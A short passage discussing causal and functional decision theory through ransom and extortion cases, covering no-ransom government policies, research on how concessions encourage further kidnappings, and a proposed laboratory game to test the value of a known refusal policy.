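In the running case, nobody learns whether the victim paid, so refusing can't influence anyone else, but real refusals can. A government that lets a hostage die rather than pay a ransom hopes that kidnappers will hear of it and leave its other citizens alone. A CDT agent could make the same choice if it thought the future benefits were large enough. Evidence that such policies work is therefore evidence that a reputation for refusing is valuable, and doesn't help to decide between CDT and FDT.

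Refusing to pay a ransom often harms one person and protects others. Detotto and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Brandt and Sandler that each concession leads to two or three more abductions. A family that pays gets its relative back, while the later victims are probably strangers. So each family may prefer to pay, even if all families would be safer in a country where nobody did. The United States leaves this conflict largely unresolved. Its government refuses to pay ransoms, but Jenkins notes that it doesn't prosecute families who do.

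A laboratory game could come closer to the thought experiment by pairing strangers for a single round and keeping their choices secret from everyone else. Some extortionists would see the victim's policy before deciding whether to make a threat, and others wouldn't. Comparing the two groups would show how much refusers gain when extortionists know they will refuse.
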